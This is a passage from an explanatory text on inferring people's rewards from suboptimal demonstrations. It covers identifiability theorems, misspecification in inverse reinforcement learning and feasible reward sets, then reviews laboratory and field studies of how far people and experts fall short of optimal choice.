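These methods need less computation and less guesswork about the form of the reward or the transitions, but they still assume that people choose optimally given their shocks. Methods that do without the transition probabilities also assume rational expectations, because they treat the recorded next states as what the person expected. Simulated tests like Khwaja and Srivastava's generate data from agents who fit the model exactly, so they measure how well an estimator recovers preferences when the optimality assumption is true. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little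 work has been done on inferring rewards from people who choose suboptimally, or on telling whether such people are failing to optimise or acting on mistaken beliefs.

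## What can be inferred from a demonstrator who is not optimal

An analyst who can't assume that a person chooses optimally knows neither the person's rewards nor how their choices depend on those rewards. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, however much of it the analyst sees.

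### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner represents all the person's skills, biases and habits. A planner and a reward fit the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume the analyst already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so that sampling error doesn't affect the argument.

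Suppose someone in the two-step problem always goes from A and always turns right in B. Each row of the table gives a planner and a set of rewards that fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Stop | Go | Left | Right | Policy that maximises these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 4 | 0 | 10 | 12 | go, then right |
| Always takes the worst action | −4 | 0 | −10 | −12 | stop |
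| Plans to turn left, but turns right out of habit | 4 | 0 | 10 | 2 | go, then left |

In the top row, the person likes turning right for a reason the original figures left out. The middle row reverses the planner and every reward, so the person goes and turns right because that gives the lowest total reward. In the bottom row, the person has the original rewards and goes because they expect to turn left, but turns right out of habit when they arrive. A program serving this person should act differently in each case, but the record does not show which case is true.

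The reversal works for any pair of planner and reward, because minimising $-R$ leads to the same behaviour as maximising $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that every possible reward fits some planner, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. The record of behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

A theorem by Everitt and colleagues limits how well a program can do in this position. Whatever policy it follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest loss possible for any policy under any reward function. In B, with rewards between −1 and 1, the greatest possible loss is 2. A program that always turns left loses 2 if left is worth −1 and right is worth 1. Tossing a coin limits the worst expected loss to 1, and no program can guarantee a smaller one.

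### Why more environments do not help

Watching an optimal agent in several environments narrows down its reward. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two environments can be enough if their transitions differ sufficiently and the expert follows the maximum-entropy model. This result depends on knowing the planner.

Now suppose the analyst does not know the planner, and swaps the destinations of the two roads out of B. If the person keeps turning right, they may have a habit, or they may enjoy right turns. If they switch to the left, they may want the destination, or they may have a habit of following a landmark that moved with the destination. The experiment can rule out one combination of planner and reward, but the same reward paired with some other planner will always fit the behaviour. No environment can separate the top two rows of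 the table, because they predict the same behaviour in every environment.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They show that some useless pairs of reward and planner are always among the simplest that fit. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

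These pairs are short because a small extension to the shortest program that produces any fitting pair will produce one of them. The extension applies the planner to the reward, which gives the policy $\pi$, and then turns $\pi$ into one of the useless pairs. In a reasonable programming language this takes only a few lines, so a useless pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length does not change this.

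Simplicity favours the useless pairs only if the sensible pair is also much longer, which is a conjecture. The evidence for it is that human error is complicated. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to specify the strength of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people what it was rational to do in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. Their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

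The conjecture is the weakest part of the case. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to describe it might be to state a person's rewards and biases and calculate the behaviour from them. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the useless pairs would be slightly longer because they need the wrapping as well as the same calculation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that judging which actions are errors adds information that the behaviour lacks, but this is true only if the shortest description of the behaviour does not already contain that judgement.

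The reversed pair is a problem either way, because its length differs from that of the sensible pair by only the few symbols needed to reverse both parts. Which pair is shorter can depend on the programming language. Control engineers, for instance, usually write a goal as a cost to minimise rather than a reward to maximise. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to conclude that a person wants something rather than its exact opposite.

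### What other evidence adds

People often agree when they infer someone's goals, and Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that they can do this even when the actions they watch end in failure. Their program does it by modelling people as planners with limited abilities who alternate between planning and acting. An observer who assumes this can treat a walk down a dead end as evidence that the walker wanted something on the other side.

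Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can judge one another's goals. They attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which people do not learn from observation alone. Everyday judgement is therefore consistent with the theorem, and it suggests that workable assumptions exist. Researchers can build in some of their own. Shah and colleagues, for example, learn a planner from data but start from one close to softmax choice.

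People's comments on their actions, and their corrections, can also help. Suppose the person turns right and says they meant to turn left, or presses an undo button. Formally, these are also actions, and some combination of planner and reward will explain them. Perhaps the person likes right turns and also likes pretending to regret them. An analyst who treats the remark as evidence of a mistake has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their mistakes. This assumption is much weaker than optimal choice, and it can settle many cases at once. Preferences can still be learned this way under the theorem, but the assumption has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel reached the same conclusion when they asked which of a person's conflicting decisions to exclude.

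Evidence about how a person reached a decision could also distinguish between the explanations. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have decided from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. Her rewards under the two explanations are exact opposites. Someone who could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's confidence could tell which explanation was true, but they would first need to know what the relevant activity in her brain represented.

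Manipulation raises the same difficulty. If an advertisement pressures people into buying something, an analyst who assumes that buyers are always rational will conclude that they like it. But the analyst could explain the sales equally well by assuming that the buyers' preferences stayed the same and their decision-making failed under pressure.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) explicitly separates "normative" factors, which the analyst imposes, from "descriptive" ones, which the analyst learns from the data. For example, an analyst might impose a goal and then learn how optimistic the person's beliefs are. The study of tennis serves similarly took the wish to win as given.

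### Why better predictions do not identify mistakes

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers even this version wide open. The table predicts the person perfectly, but a program that follows it would repeat the person's mistakes. To do better, the program needs a model of those mistakes, so that it can tell which parts of the person's behaviour to leave out.

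Predicting the demonstrator's turns more accurately does not provide that model. In the log of 100 visits to B, the best possible predictor assigns a 90% chance to a right turn. It is equally accurate whether the mistakes were the 90 right turns or the 10 left turns.

A complete model of human error would require knowing what a person would do without error, and Christiano doubts that this question always has a good answer. He writes that if we tried in a principled way to work out what the human brain is optimising, we would most likely get something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hopes to learn. He thinks simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks where people behave approximately rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he expects them to fail for designing a city or running a company.

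### Which modelling errors leave the reward usable

In practice, analysts usually have a model of the demonstrator that is partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong it can be. In their framework, the person's true reward $R^*$ produces behaviour through a model $g$, while the analyst assumes a different model $f$. With unlimited data, the analyst arrives at some reward $R_h$ that satisfies

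$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)$$

Skalse and Abate ask when every such $R_h$ has the same best policies as $R^*$, and when every such $R_h$ meets the stricter standard of ranking all policies in the same order as $R^*$.

| Model the analyst assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | none | none; the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
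| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the best actions are the most probable and every action sometimes occurs | a wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | some, with no simple description | a wrong noise level |

Assuming the wrong noise level does little harm, because softmax choice depends only on the ratio of Q-values to noise. If the person's noise level is 5 and the analyst assumes 1, the inferred rewards are a fifth of their true size, so left appears to be worth 1.6 more than right instead of 8. The values of all policies shrink by the same factor, so their order does not change.

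The size of the rewards matters when a program has to compare people. Suppose it serves two people who both gain 8 from a left turn, and it assumes a noise level of 1 for each. If one person's noise level is actually 5, the program will give the other person's interests five times as much weight.

The assumed noise level also has to be wrong by the same factor everywhere. Suppose the true level is 5 in A and 1 in B, and the analyst assumes 1 in both. Left still appears to be worth 8 more than right, but going now appears to be worth only 1 more than stopping, when the true difference is 5. Under the inferred rewards, the best policy is still to go and turn left. But suppose the program has faulty steering and turns the wrong way half the time. Going is then worth $0.9\times6=5.4$ to it, compared with 4 for stopping. Under the inferred rewards, however, the wrong turns reduce the value of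 going by an average of 3.6, which is more than its advantage of 1 over stopping, so the program stops.

Someone who turns right in B most of the time fails even the looser standard, because their most probable action is not the best one. A person who fits the maximum causal entropy model can also fail it if the analyst assumes the Boltzmann-rational model. At a noise level of 1, that person values a state with ten options worth 9 each at $9+\log 10\approx11.3$. They will usually choose it over a state with a single option worth 10, although the single option is better.

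Neither softmax model is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person with the original rewards has a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise level of 1, but the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.5. Rewards of 4 for stopping, 20 for going, −22 for left and −30 for right then fit the behaviour perfectly, since going is worth $20-0.5\times22=9$ as before. At the person's real discount factor, these rewards make going worth only $20-0.9\times22=0.2$, so a program that maximises them stops. Wrong transition probabilities can cause similar errors. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising because researchers often choose that number somewhat arbitrarily. Outside knowledge about the rewards can sometimes remove the problem. For example, if only one step in the whole task earns anything, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best.

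These results are all-or-nothing, and Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct discount factors and transitions would give similar policies. However, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error and shows that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

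To compare two rewards, Skalse and Abate first remove the differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as those due to a potential. They then scale both rewards to the same length and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for exact opposites. Simply subtracting one reward from the other would not work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing any decision, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but lead to opposite policies.

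State B on its own shows how a small error can have a large effect. A noisy person with $\sigma=200$ turns left 51% of the time, although left is worth 8 more. If a slight habit lowers that to 49%, an analyst who assumes softmax choice concludes that right is better, and the distance rises from 0 to 1. With $\sigma=1$, the person would turn left more than 99.9% of the time, and a habit of that size would not change the ranking. In this example at least, the effect of a small error depends on how consistently the person chooses the better action.

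### Sets of feasible rewards

An analyst can also avoid modelling the mistakes and rely only on a limit to their cost. A declared bound on a demonstrator's shortfall rules out every reward under which their behaviour would be worse than that. The rewards that remain form the demonstrator's feasible set, and with several demonstrators the analyst keeps only the rewards that are in every set:

$$\mathcal{R}=\bigcap_k\Big\{r:\ \max_{d}\,r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\le\varepsilon_k\Big\}$$

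Here $d_k$ lists the share of discounted time that demonstrator $k$ spends on each state and action, $\varepsilon_k$ is that demonstrator's declared bound, and the maximum is over all policies. Poiani and colleagues showed that adding weaker demonstrators to an optimal one narrows the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* is about what analysts can recover when nobody in the group is optimal.

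The paper fixes the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. In B alone, rewards of 10 and 2 become 0.83 and 0.17, so left is worth 0.67 more than right. The table shows which values of this gap are consistent with three imperfect demonstrators. A negative gap means right is better.

| Share of left turns | Declared bound | Smallest gap allowed | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
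| 90% | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.60 | −1 | 0.67 |
| All three together | | −0.08 | 0.67 |

The person who turns left 90% of the time rules out almost every reward that favours right. The person who usually turns right gives the tightest upper limit on the reward gap, because with a larger gap their mistakes would lose more than 0.60 in reward. But this second person's behaviour alone doesn't show whether left or right is better, since an upper bound on someone's mistakes is always compatible with their having made none. This is still an improvement on softmax inference, which would lead us to conclude from the same behaviour that right is better.

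A gap of zero satisfies every bound, so the paper adds further constraints to avoid uninformative rewards of this kind.

A new demonstrator never enlarges the set, and the paper gives a condition that guarantees they shrink it. Suppose earlier demonstrators have tried $|Z|$ combinations of state and action, and the newcomer spends a share $\alpha$ of their time on other combinations. The set shrinks if the newcomer's bound is below $\alpha/|Z|$. A reward spread evenly over the $|Z|$ combinations makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, so their bounds allow it. The newcomer would fall short of optimal by exactly $\alpha/|Z|$ under that reward, so a bound below that amount rules it out. With 50 combinations and a newcomer who spends a fifth of their time elsewhere, the bound has to be below 0.004 to meet this condition. This threshold is small partly because a total reward of 1 has to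 cover at least 50 combinations.

Two theorems limit how far the truly best policy could fall short under any reward left in the set. Both assume that the declared bounds do not exclude the true reward. In one of them, the limit is

$$\min_{(d,\varepsilon)}\big\{\lVert d-d^*\rVert_1+\varepsilon\big\}$$

where $d^*$ gives the best policy's shares of time and the minimum covers all the demonstrators and weighted averages of them. The limit is low only if some mixture of demonstrators behaves much like the best policy. In B, the person who turns left 90% of the time gives a limit of $0.2+0.07=0.27$, although the actual worst case is only 0.08.

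The other theorem does not need a demonstrator close to the best policy. Take a reward $\tilde r$ under which the best policy falls short by more than $\delta$. The theorem requires a reference reward that makes the best policy optimal, and a demonstrator who meets two conditions. Under the reference reward, their shortfall must be within $\delta$ of their bound. Under $\tilde r$, the best policy must beat them by more than it does under the reference reward. Their total shortfall under $\tilde r$ is then more than

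$$\delta+(\varepsilon_k-\delta)=\varepsilon_k$$

so their bound rules out $\tilde r$. If this holds for every such $\tilde r$, the best policy falls short by at most $\delta$ under all the rewards that remain. The paper shows that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough to meet the condition.

This condition is harder to meet than it may appear. If reward is given only for one action that the best policy never takes, the best policy gets no reward and outperforms nobody, so no demonstrator can meet the condition. $\delta$ therefore cannot be smaller than the largest share of time that anyone could spend on such an action. In a one-off choice like B, that share is 1 and the guarantee is empty, but in long tasks with many different states the share can be much smaller.

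The same paper proves that two common estimators can stay wrong where the feasible set succeeds. One fits a maximum entropy model, with each demonstrator's noise level based on their declared bound. The other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. For each estimator, there is a constant $C$ such that finite data sets can bring the limit in the first theorem arbitrarily close to zero while the best policy under any reward the estimator can return still falls short by at least $C$.

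Both estimators combine all the demonstrations into a single objective. Fitting by maximum likelihood also tends to give high rewards to common actions, whether or not they are good. The proof uses specially constructed data, so it does not show how often these failures happen in practice. Ranking methods also cannot use demonstrators who are equally skilled but specialise in different tasks.

The feasible-set method depends on accurate bounds. If the person who usually turns right declares a shortfall of 0.10 instead of 0.60, the largest gap they allow is 0.11, which rules out the true reward. Adding more demonstrators cannot make the true reward feasible again.

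### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some demonstrators make mistakes only because they have not yet learned what is best for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film recommendation system whose user tries several genres before deciding they enjoy thrillers most. The system sees what the user chooses but not how much they enjoy it.

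One of their models assumes a "no-regret" learner, meaning a person whose average missed reward per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. A system can do almost as well as this person by always guessing that the person's latest action was the best one. Each guess repeats the person's choice one step later, so the system's total loss is at most the person's loss plus 1. With several states, the system guesses the last action taken in each state, and the extra loss is at most 1 per state.

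Under this assumption, however, no method is guaranteed to learn the size of the rewards. A person who ends up always turning left in B might gain 8 from it or only 0.8. The system's estimate of the amount can therefore stay just as wrong no matter how long it watches.

The other model assumes that the person keeps making softmax choices while their own estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The size of the rewards can then be inferred from the person's remaining mistakes, since mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the simple method of treating the whole history as if it came from one fixed softmax policy works if the noise level and the sum of the rewards are known. Suppose a person with $\sigma=5$ turns left half the time on their first 100 visits to B, and 83% of the time after that. After 200 visits, the overall frequencies give an estimate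 that left is worth about 3.5 more than right. After 10,000 visits the estimate is 7.9, close to the true 8.

Both models assume that the person eventually learns what is best for them. If they settle into turning right even though it is worse for them, a system that guesses their latest action will turn right too, and one that uses the frequencies will wrongly infer that right is better.

### Demonstrators who teach

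People who know that a program is learning from them may deliberately depart from optimal behaviour. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game between a person who knows the reward and a robot that does not. Both players score according to the person's reward, so the person's best strategy can include an action that yields less reward now but teaches the robot something useful.

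Suppose that stopping in A earns 12 instead of 4, while going to B is still worth 9. A person acting alone always stops, so the record contains no visits to B. If the robot later has to start in B, it has no data on which way to turn, and a random turn earns 6 on average. If the person instead goes to B once and turns left, the person gives up 3, but the robot gains 4 on every later visit.

This works only if the robot knows that the person is teaching. If it treats the demonstration as optimal behaviour, it will conclude that going is better than stopping, and will lose 3 every time it starts in A. Conversely, if the person ends up in B by accident and turns right out of habit, a robot that expects a lesson will mistake the habit for one and learn to turn right.

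## Laboratory tests of whether people choose optimally

When people seem to choose badly in everyday life, they may have a reason that the analyst has overlooked. Experimenters can reduce this doubt by setting the payoffs themselves. They can then calculate the best choice, or at least check whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, and measure how far and in what pattern people depart from that standard. But the participants are usually students or survey volunteers who spend about an hour on an unfamiliar task, so these experiments are weak evidence about how experienced people behave in their own work.

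### Consistency over 25 budgets

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, the participant saw a line on a graph and chose a position on it, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. On a line running from 100 blue points to 50 red points, for example, each extra red point meant giving up two blue ones. The computer then selected one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. The experimenters paid each participant for one randomly chosen round, at one euro for every four points.

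A cautious person might split the points so that both accounts hold the same number, while a bold one might put everything in the cheaper account. Either can pass the test, which measures only whether some stable preference could explain all 25 choices. On Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 means no contradictions, the mean score was 0.881 and the median 0.93. About 23% of participants had no contradictions, and 45% scored above 0.95, the threshold the economist Hal Varian suggested for treating someone as close enough to consistent.

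Whether 0.881 is a high score depends on how hard the test is. In the earlier example of coffee and tea, someone who picked a random point on each week's budget line would contradict themselves only one time in eight, so passing that test would mean little. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random in their experiment. All of them violated the axiom, with a mean score of 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. The Dutch participants were clearly not choosing at random, but most were not perfectly consistent either.

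Scores also varied by age, averaging 0.920 for participants under 35 and 0.843 for those aged 65 or over. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier experiment, even though its 50 rounds made the test harder. University samples may therefore make people in general look more consistent than they are.

Choi and colleagues tested whether the consistency scores were related to decisions outside the experiment by comparing them with household wealth, using the score of whoever was most involved in the household's finances. Among 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth, after controlling for income, education, age, occupation and family. The figure ranged from 15% to 19% across their main estimates, and it barely changed when they added measures of past income, attitude to risk and conscientiousness. This is still a correlation,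 and it depends somewhat on the measure of consistency. With an alternative index devised by Varian, the correlation was significant only at the 10% level.

A different experiment on risk had also estimated how often 624 of the participants chose at random. The correlation between the two measures of reliability was only 0.18, so an analyst who estimates someone's noise level in one task has little reason to assume the same level in another.

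### Consistent choices that are still poor

Someone who puts every point in the blue account gets a perfect score of 1, because these choices fit a person who cares only about blue points. But the two accounts are equally likely to count, so whenever blue points cost more than red ones, this person makes the mistake of buying fewer points than the same money would have bought in the red account. In the Dutch sample, 29 people almost always put everything in the same account.

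Choi and colleagues used the symmetry between the accounts to detect such mistakes. Holding 20 blue points and 41 red ones is the same gamble as holding 41 blue and 20 red. So for each real choice they added a mirror image with the colours swapped, and recalculated the index for all 50 choices. The person who always picks blue now appears to pick blue when blue is expensive and red when red is expensive, which is a contradiction. The mean score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This stricter test assumes that a euro from the red account is as good as a euro from the blue account.

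Choi and colleagues also point out that people may choose consistently because they follow a simple rule to cope with a complicated problem. Someone who always splits the points evenly to save effort makes the same choices as someone with an extreme dislike of risk.

### Tasks with a computable best policy

In the budget experiment, each round is a separate choice. Kagan, Leider and Sahin (2021), in *Dynamic Decision-making in Operations Management*, studied tasks in which earlier choices affect later ones and the best policy can be found by working backwards. In their first study, 156 students each did four rounds of two tasks.

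All participants did the laptop task, in which they decided when to pay for an upgrade, knowing in advance when better laptops would come out and how much each would be worth per period. About half also did a meal task, in which they had fewer free meals than days to use them and learned the value of each day's meal only when that day arrived. The other half searched for an apartment. Each viewing cost money, later apartments tended to be better, and participants could go back to any apartment they had already seen.

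The researchers asked participants what the lowest value they would accept was in the apartment task, and which meal values they would accept in the meal task. The answers showed what participants would have done in situations that never came up, which an ordinary demonstration does not show.

| Task | Looked ahead | Used a fixed rule | Most common approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 83% | under 6% | planning three periods ahead |
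| Meals | 70% | 13% | recalculating a simple threshold each day |
| Apartments | 29% | 63% | keeping one threshold throughout a round |

The remaining participants did not fit any of the rules well.

Planning three periods ahead means acting as if the task will end after the current period and the next three. Suppose a new laptop costs 10, is worth 2 more per period than the old one, and can be used for eight periods, during which no better laptop will become available. Buying it gives a net gain of $16-10=6$. Someone planning three periods ahead counts only four periods of use, worth 8 in total, and so doesn't buy it. An analyst who assumed optimal choice would wrongly conclude that the new laptop was worth less than 1.25 more per period to this person.

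In the meal task, the most common approach was to assume that the remaining meals would have exactly their average mix of values, and to choose the single threshold that would be best in that case. People who used this approach repeated the calculation each day with the meals and days that remained. The approach ignores the benefit of being able to adjust the threshold later, but it responds to good and bad luck.

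The optimal policy was the second-best description of behaviour in both tasks. It was the closest match for fewer than half of the people who looked ahead. These matches are approximate because different policies often lead to the same action. For about a third of the participants in the laptop task and half of those in the meal task, a second policy fitted nearly as well as the first.

People also changed their approach between tasks. Those who earned more from laptops tended to earn more from meals (a correlation of 0.31) and apartments (0.23), so some people seem to be better at such problems in general. But they often used different methods to do well in different tasks, so a model of how somebody plans in one task may be wrong for the next.

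### When mistakes cost little

Participants in the apartment task favoured round-number thresholds. The most common was 70, although a higher fixed threshold would have earned more on average. They had little to gain from choosing better, since the best policy earned only 3.6% more than the average of the five most common thresholds.

In a second study with 126 new students, Kagan and colleagues gave one group an apartment task in which the best policy earned 21% more than those thresholds. They also made each point worth five times as much money. The share of people using a fixed rule fell by more than half, and the share looking ahead more than doubled. People evidently plan more carefully when planning earns them more, though fewer looked ahead here than in the laptop task.

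All the students in the second study also did a new task about an old car. Each period they could drive it and earn a small payment or sell it for a large one. The car became more likely to break down over time, and a breakdown ended the chance to sell. The best policy was to keep driving until the last period, but people sold earlier about half the time. Kagan and colleagues classed 10% of the students as optimal, by a strict standard, and 41% as following a fixed rule. They suggest that tasks with a single stopping point lead people to fix on one target, but describe this as speculation.

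A cheap mistake can still badly mislead someone who is trying to infer rewards. In a simpler search problem, apartment values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, each viewing costs $c$, and there is no limit on viewings. The best threshold $z$ is the point where one more viewing is expected to gain exactly what it costs:

$$\frac{(100-z)^2}{200}=c$$

If a viewing costs 2, the best threshold is 80, and the searcher averages 80 after costs. Someone who sets the threshold at 70 because it is a round number averages 78.3, only 2% less. But an analyst who assumes that 70 is optimal will solve the equation for $c$ and conclude that a viewing costs this person 4.5, more than double the true cost. A program could therefore safely copy these demonstrations, but it would learn the wrong reward if it assumed they were optimal.

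### Working now or later

Experimenters cannot control how much people dislike a chore, but they can ask people in advance how much of it they will do, then ask again on the day. People with present bias, who give extra weight to whatever happens now, will agree to less work on the day than they did in advance.

Many early experiments looked for present bias in choices about money. These choices are an imperfect test because people can save or borrow, so they need not spend money when they receive it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger compared choices about money and work in *Working over Time* (2015), and found very little inconsistency over money but considerably more over work. Present bias in the work choices also predicted who would want a binding commitment, which suggests that at least some of these people knew they had a self-control problem and were not just changing their minds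 at random.

Cerrone and co-authors (2026) separated the two more cleanly in a three-day online experiment. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do, either that day or on a later day, at several rates of pay. They also predicted what they would choose on the later day. All the pay arrived on the third day, so it was immediate for decisions made that day and delayed for earlier decisions.

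People chose 14% fewer tasks when they had to do the work the same day, and predicted they would choose 10% fewer. This suggests they partly foresaw their own bias, although the gap between the two figures was not statistically significant. Changing the payment date made a difference of about 1%, which was indistinguishable from zero. People varied a lot, and only 47 of the 80 analysed showed present bias over work.

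The estimates of the present-bias factor for effort ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. At 0.75, people give work due today $1/0.75\approx1.33$ times as much weight as the same work considered in advance. An analyst who sees only same-day choices and assumes no present bias would therefore overestimate people's dislike of the work, as they judge it in advance, by about a third.

The 80 people were those left from 138 recruits. Some had dropped out or left answers missing. The researchers also excluded those who never varied their answers and those who most often broke basic rules, such as doing at least as much work when the pay is higher. These exclusions make the estimates less noisy, but they remove the people whose behaviour was furthest from the model.

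Each day, Cerrone and co-authors carried out one randomly selected decision, so no single choice was certain to take effect. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain. People's ordinary actions usually take effect, so experiments that select a decision at random may underestimate the present bias in demonstrations.

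### Weighing evidence

Even someone who plans perfectly will choose badly if they misread the evidence. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) re-analysed several experiments on how people interpret evidence, including one that Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether ran with Californian students and published in 1995. The experimenters picked one of two bingo cages by a random procedure and drew six balls from it, putting each one back. Two thirds of the balls in cage A were marked N, and half of those in cage B were. The students knew the chance that each cage would be picked and saw the six draws, then had to judge which cage the balls had more likely come from.

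Bayes' rule gives the right answer. The odds in favour of A are the odds before the draw, multiplied by how much more probable the draw is under A than under B. If A had a one-in-three chance of being picked and four of the six balls had an N, the odds are

$$\frac{1/3}{2/3}\times\frac{(2/3)^4(1/3)^2}{(1/2)^6}\approx0.5\times1.40\approx0.70$$

That makes the probability of A about 41%, so B is the better answer. Someone who forgot the starting odds would get odds of 1.40 and answer A.

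Mu and colleagues measure efficiency as a person's chance of naming the right cage, divided by the chance for someone who always follows Bayes' rule. The 221 students in their re-analysis averaged about 93%, and those who could win a $10 bonus did not do significantly better than the rest. As with the budget scores, this average needs a benchmark. The starting chance of cage A was a third, a half or two thirds. If those were equally common, someone tossing a coin would score about 72%, and someone ignoring the starting chances would score about 96%. A person can therefore score above 90% while making a basic error of reasoning.

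The students made fewer mistakes when the evidence was stronger, as softmax choice predicts, but they still made some when it was overwhelming. Mu and colleagues explain both with a model in which each person first forms a belief $p$ that the cage is A, and then makes a softmax choice based on it:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_0+w_1\log\frac{f_A}{f_B}+w_2\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the starting chance of A, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the probabilities of the draw if it came from cage A or cage B. Bayes' rule sets $w_0=0$ and the other two weights to 1. The estimated weights were 2.38 for the draw and 1.86 for the starting odds, so the typical student gave too much weight to the draw relative to the starting odds. Psychologists call this the representativeness heuristic.

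The data strongly reject a model in which people follow Bayes' rule and only their choices are noisy. When Mu and colleagues put the noise in the beliefs instead, the two weights were almost equal, and they could not reject Bayes' rule. That model fits less well, but the comparison shows that whether people appear biased depends partly on what the analyst assumes about noise. People also differed widely from one another, and the most efficient group came close to following Bayes' rule.

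Very different beliefs can also lead to almost the same choices. Suppose one person has weights of 0.8 and a noise level of 0.2, and another has weights of 0.008 and a noise level of 0.002. After the draw in the example, the first thinks A has a 43% chance and the second thinks it has a 49.9% chance, yet both say A about 33% of the time. Mu and colleagues show that telling the two apart is possible only with starting odds so extreme that experiments rarely include them.

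Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that people in the laboratory choose suboptimally because their beliefs don't follow Bayes' rule. The cage choices alone are stronger evidence that people choose suboptimally than that their beliefs are the reason, because those beliefs can't be inferred from the choices with much certainty. For better evidence on beliefs, Mu and colleagues use experiments by Charles Holt and Angela Smith, who asked 46 people to state the probability of cage A and designed the payment so that an honest answer paid best. Records of behaviour outside the laboratory seldom include stated probabilities like these.

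## Field studies that compare experts with a computed optimum

Professional athletes, managers and doctors have years of practice and a lot to gain from choosing well, so their demonstrations should be closer to optimal than those of laboratory volunteers. To check this, researchers use past records to estimate what tends to follow each action in each situation. They then solve the Bellman equation for the best policy under those estimates and calculate how much better it would do than the expert did.

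These studies estimate the expert's shortfall from the optimum, $V^*(s)-V^{\pi}(s)$. The estimate can be wrong if the expert was pursuing a different goal than the one assumed or using information that nobody recorded, or if there are few records of actions the expert seldom took. Researchers have reached very different conclusions about whether tennis professionals serve optimally, even though players want to win and researchers have detailed records of thousands of matches.

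### Why good serves should win equally often

One player serves throughout a game of tennis and gets a second attempt on each point if the first serve misses. The server can aim to the receiver's left or right, or at their body. Fast serves leave the receiver little time to react, so they have to guess the direction. The table gives made-up chances of the server winning the point, leaving out body serves.

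| | Receiver covers left | Receiver covers right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 55% | 85% |
| Serve right | 75% | 45% |

If the receiver covers left two thirds of the time, serves to either side win 65% of points. If the receiver covers left only half the time, serves to the left win 70% and serves to the right win 60%, so the server should keep serving left until the receiver notices. When the receiver covers left two thirds of the time and the server serves to each side half the time, neither player can gain by changing strategy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Researchers can't see which side the receiver intended to cover, but they can check whether serves to each side win equally often.

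Walker and Wooders (2001) analysed about 3,000 serves from ten famous men's tennis matches and could not reject the hypothesis that serves to the left and right had equal win rates, as optimal play predicts. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) notes that 29 of their 40 comparisons showed gaps of at least five percentage points. Only two of the gaps were statistically significant, so the sample may have been too small to detect real differences.

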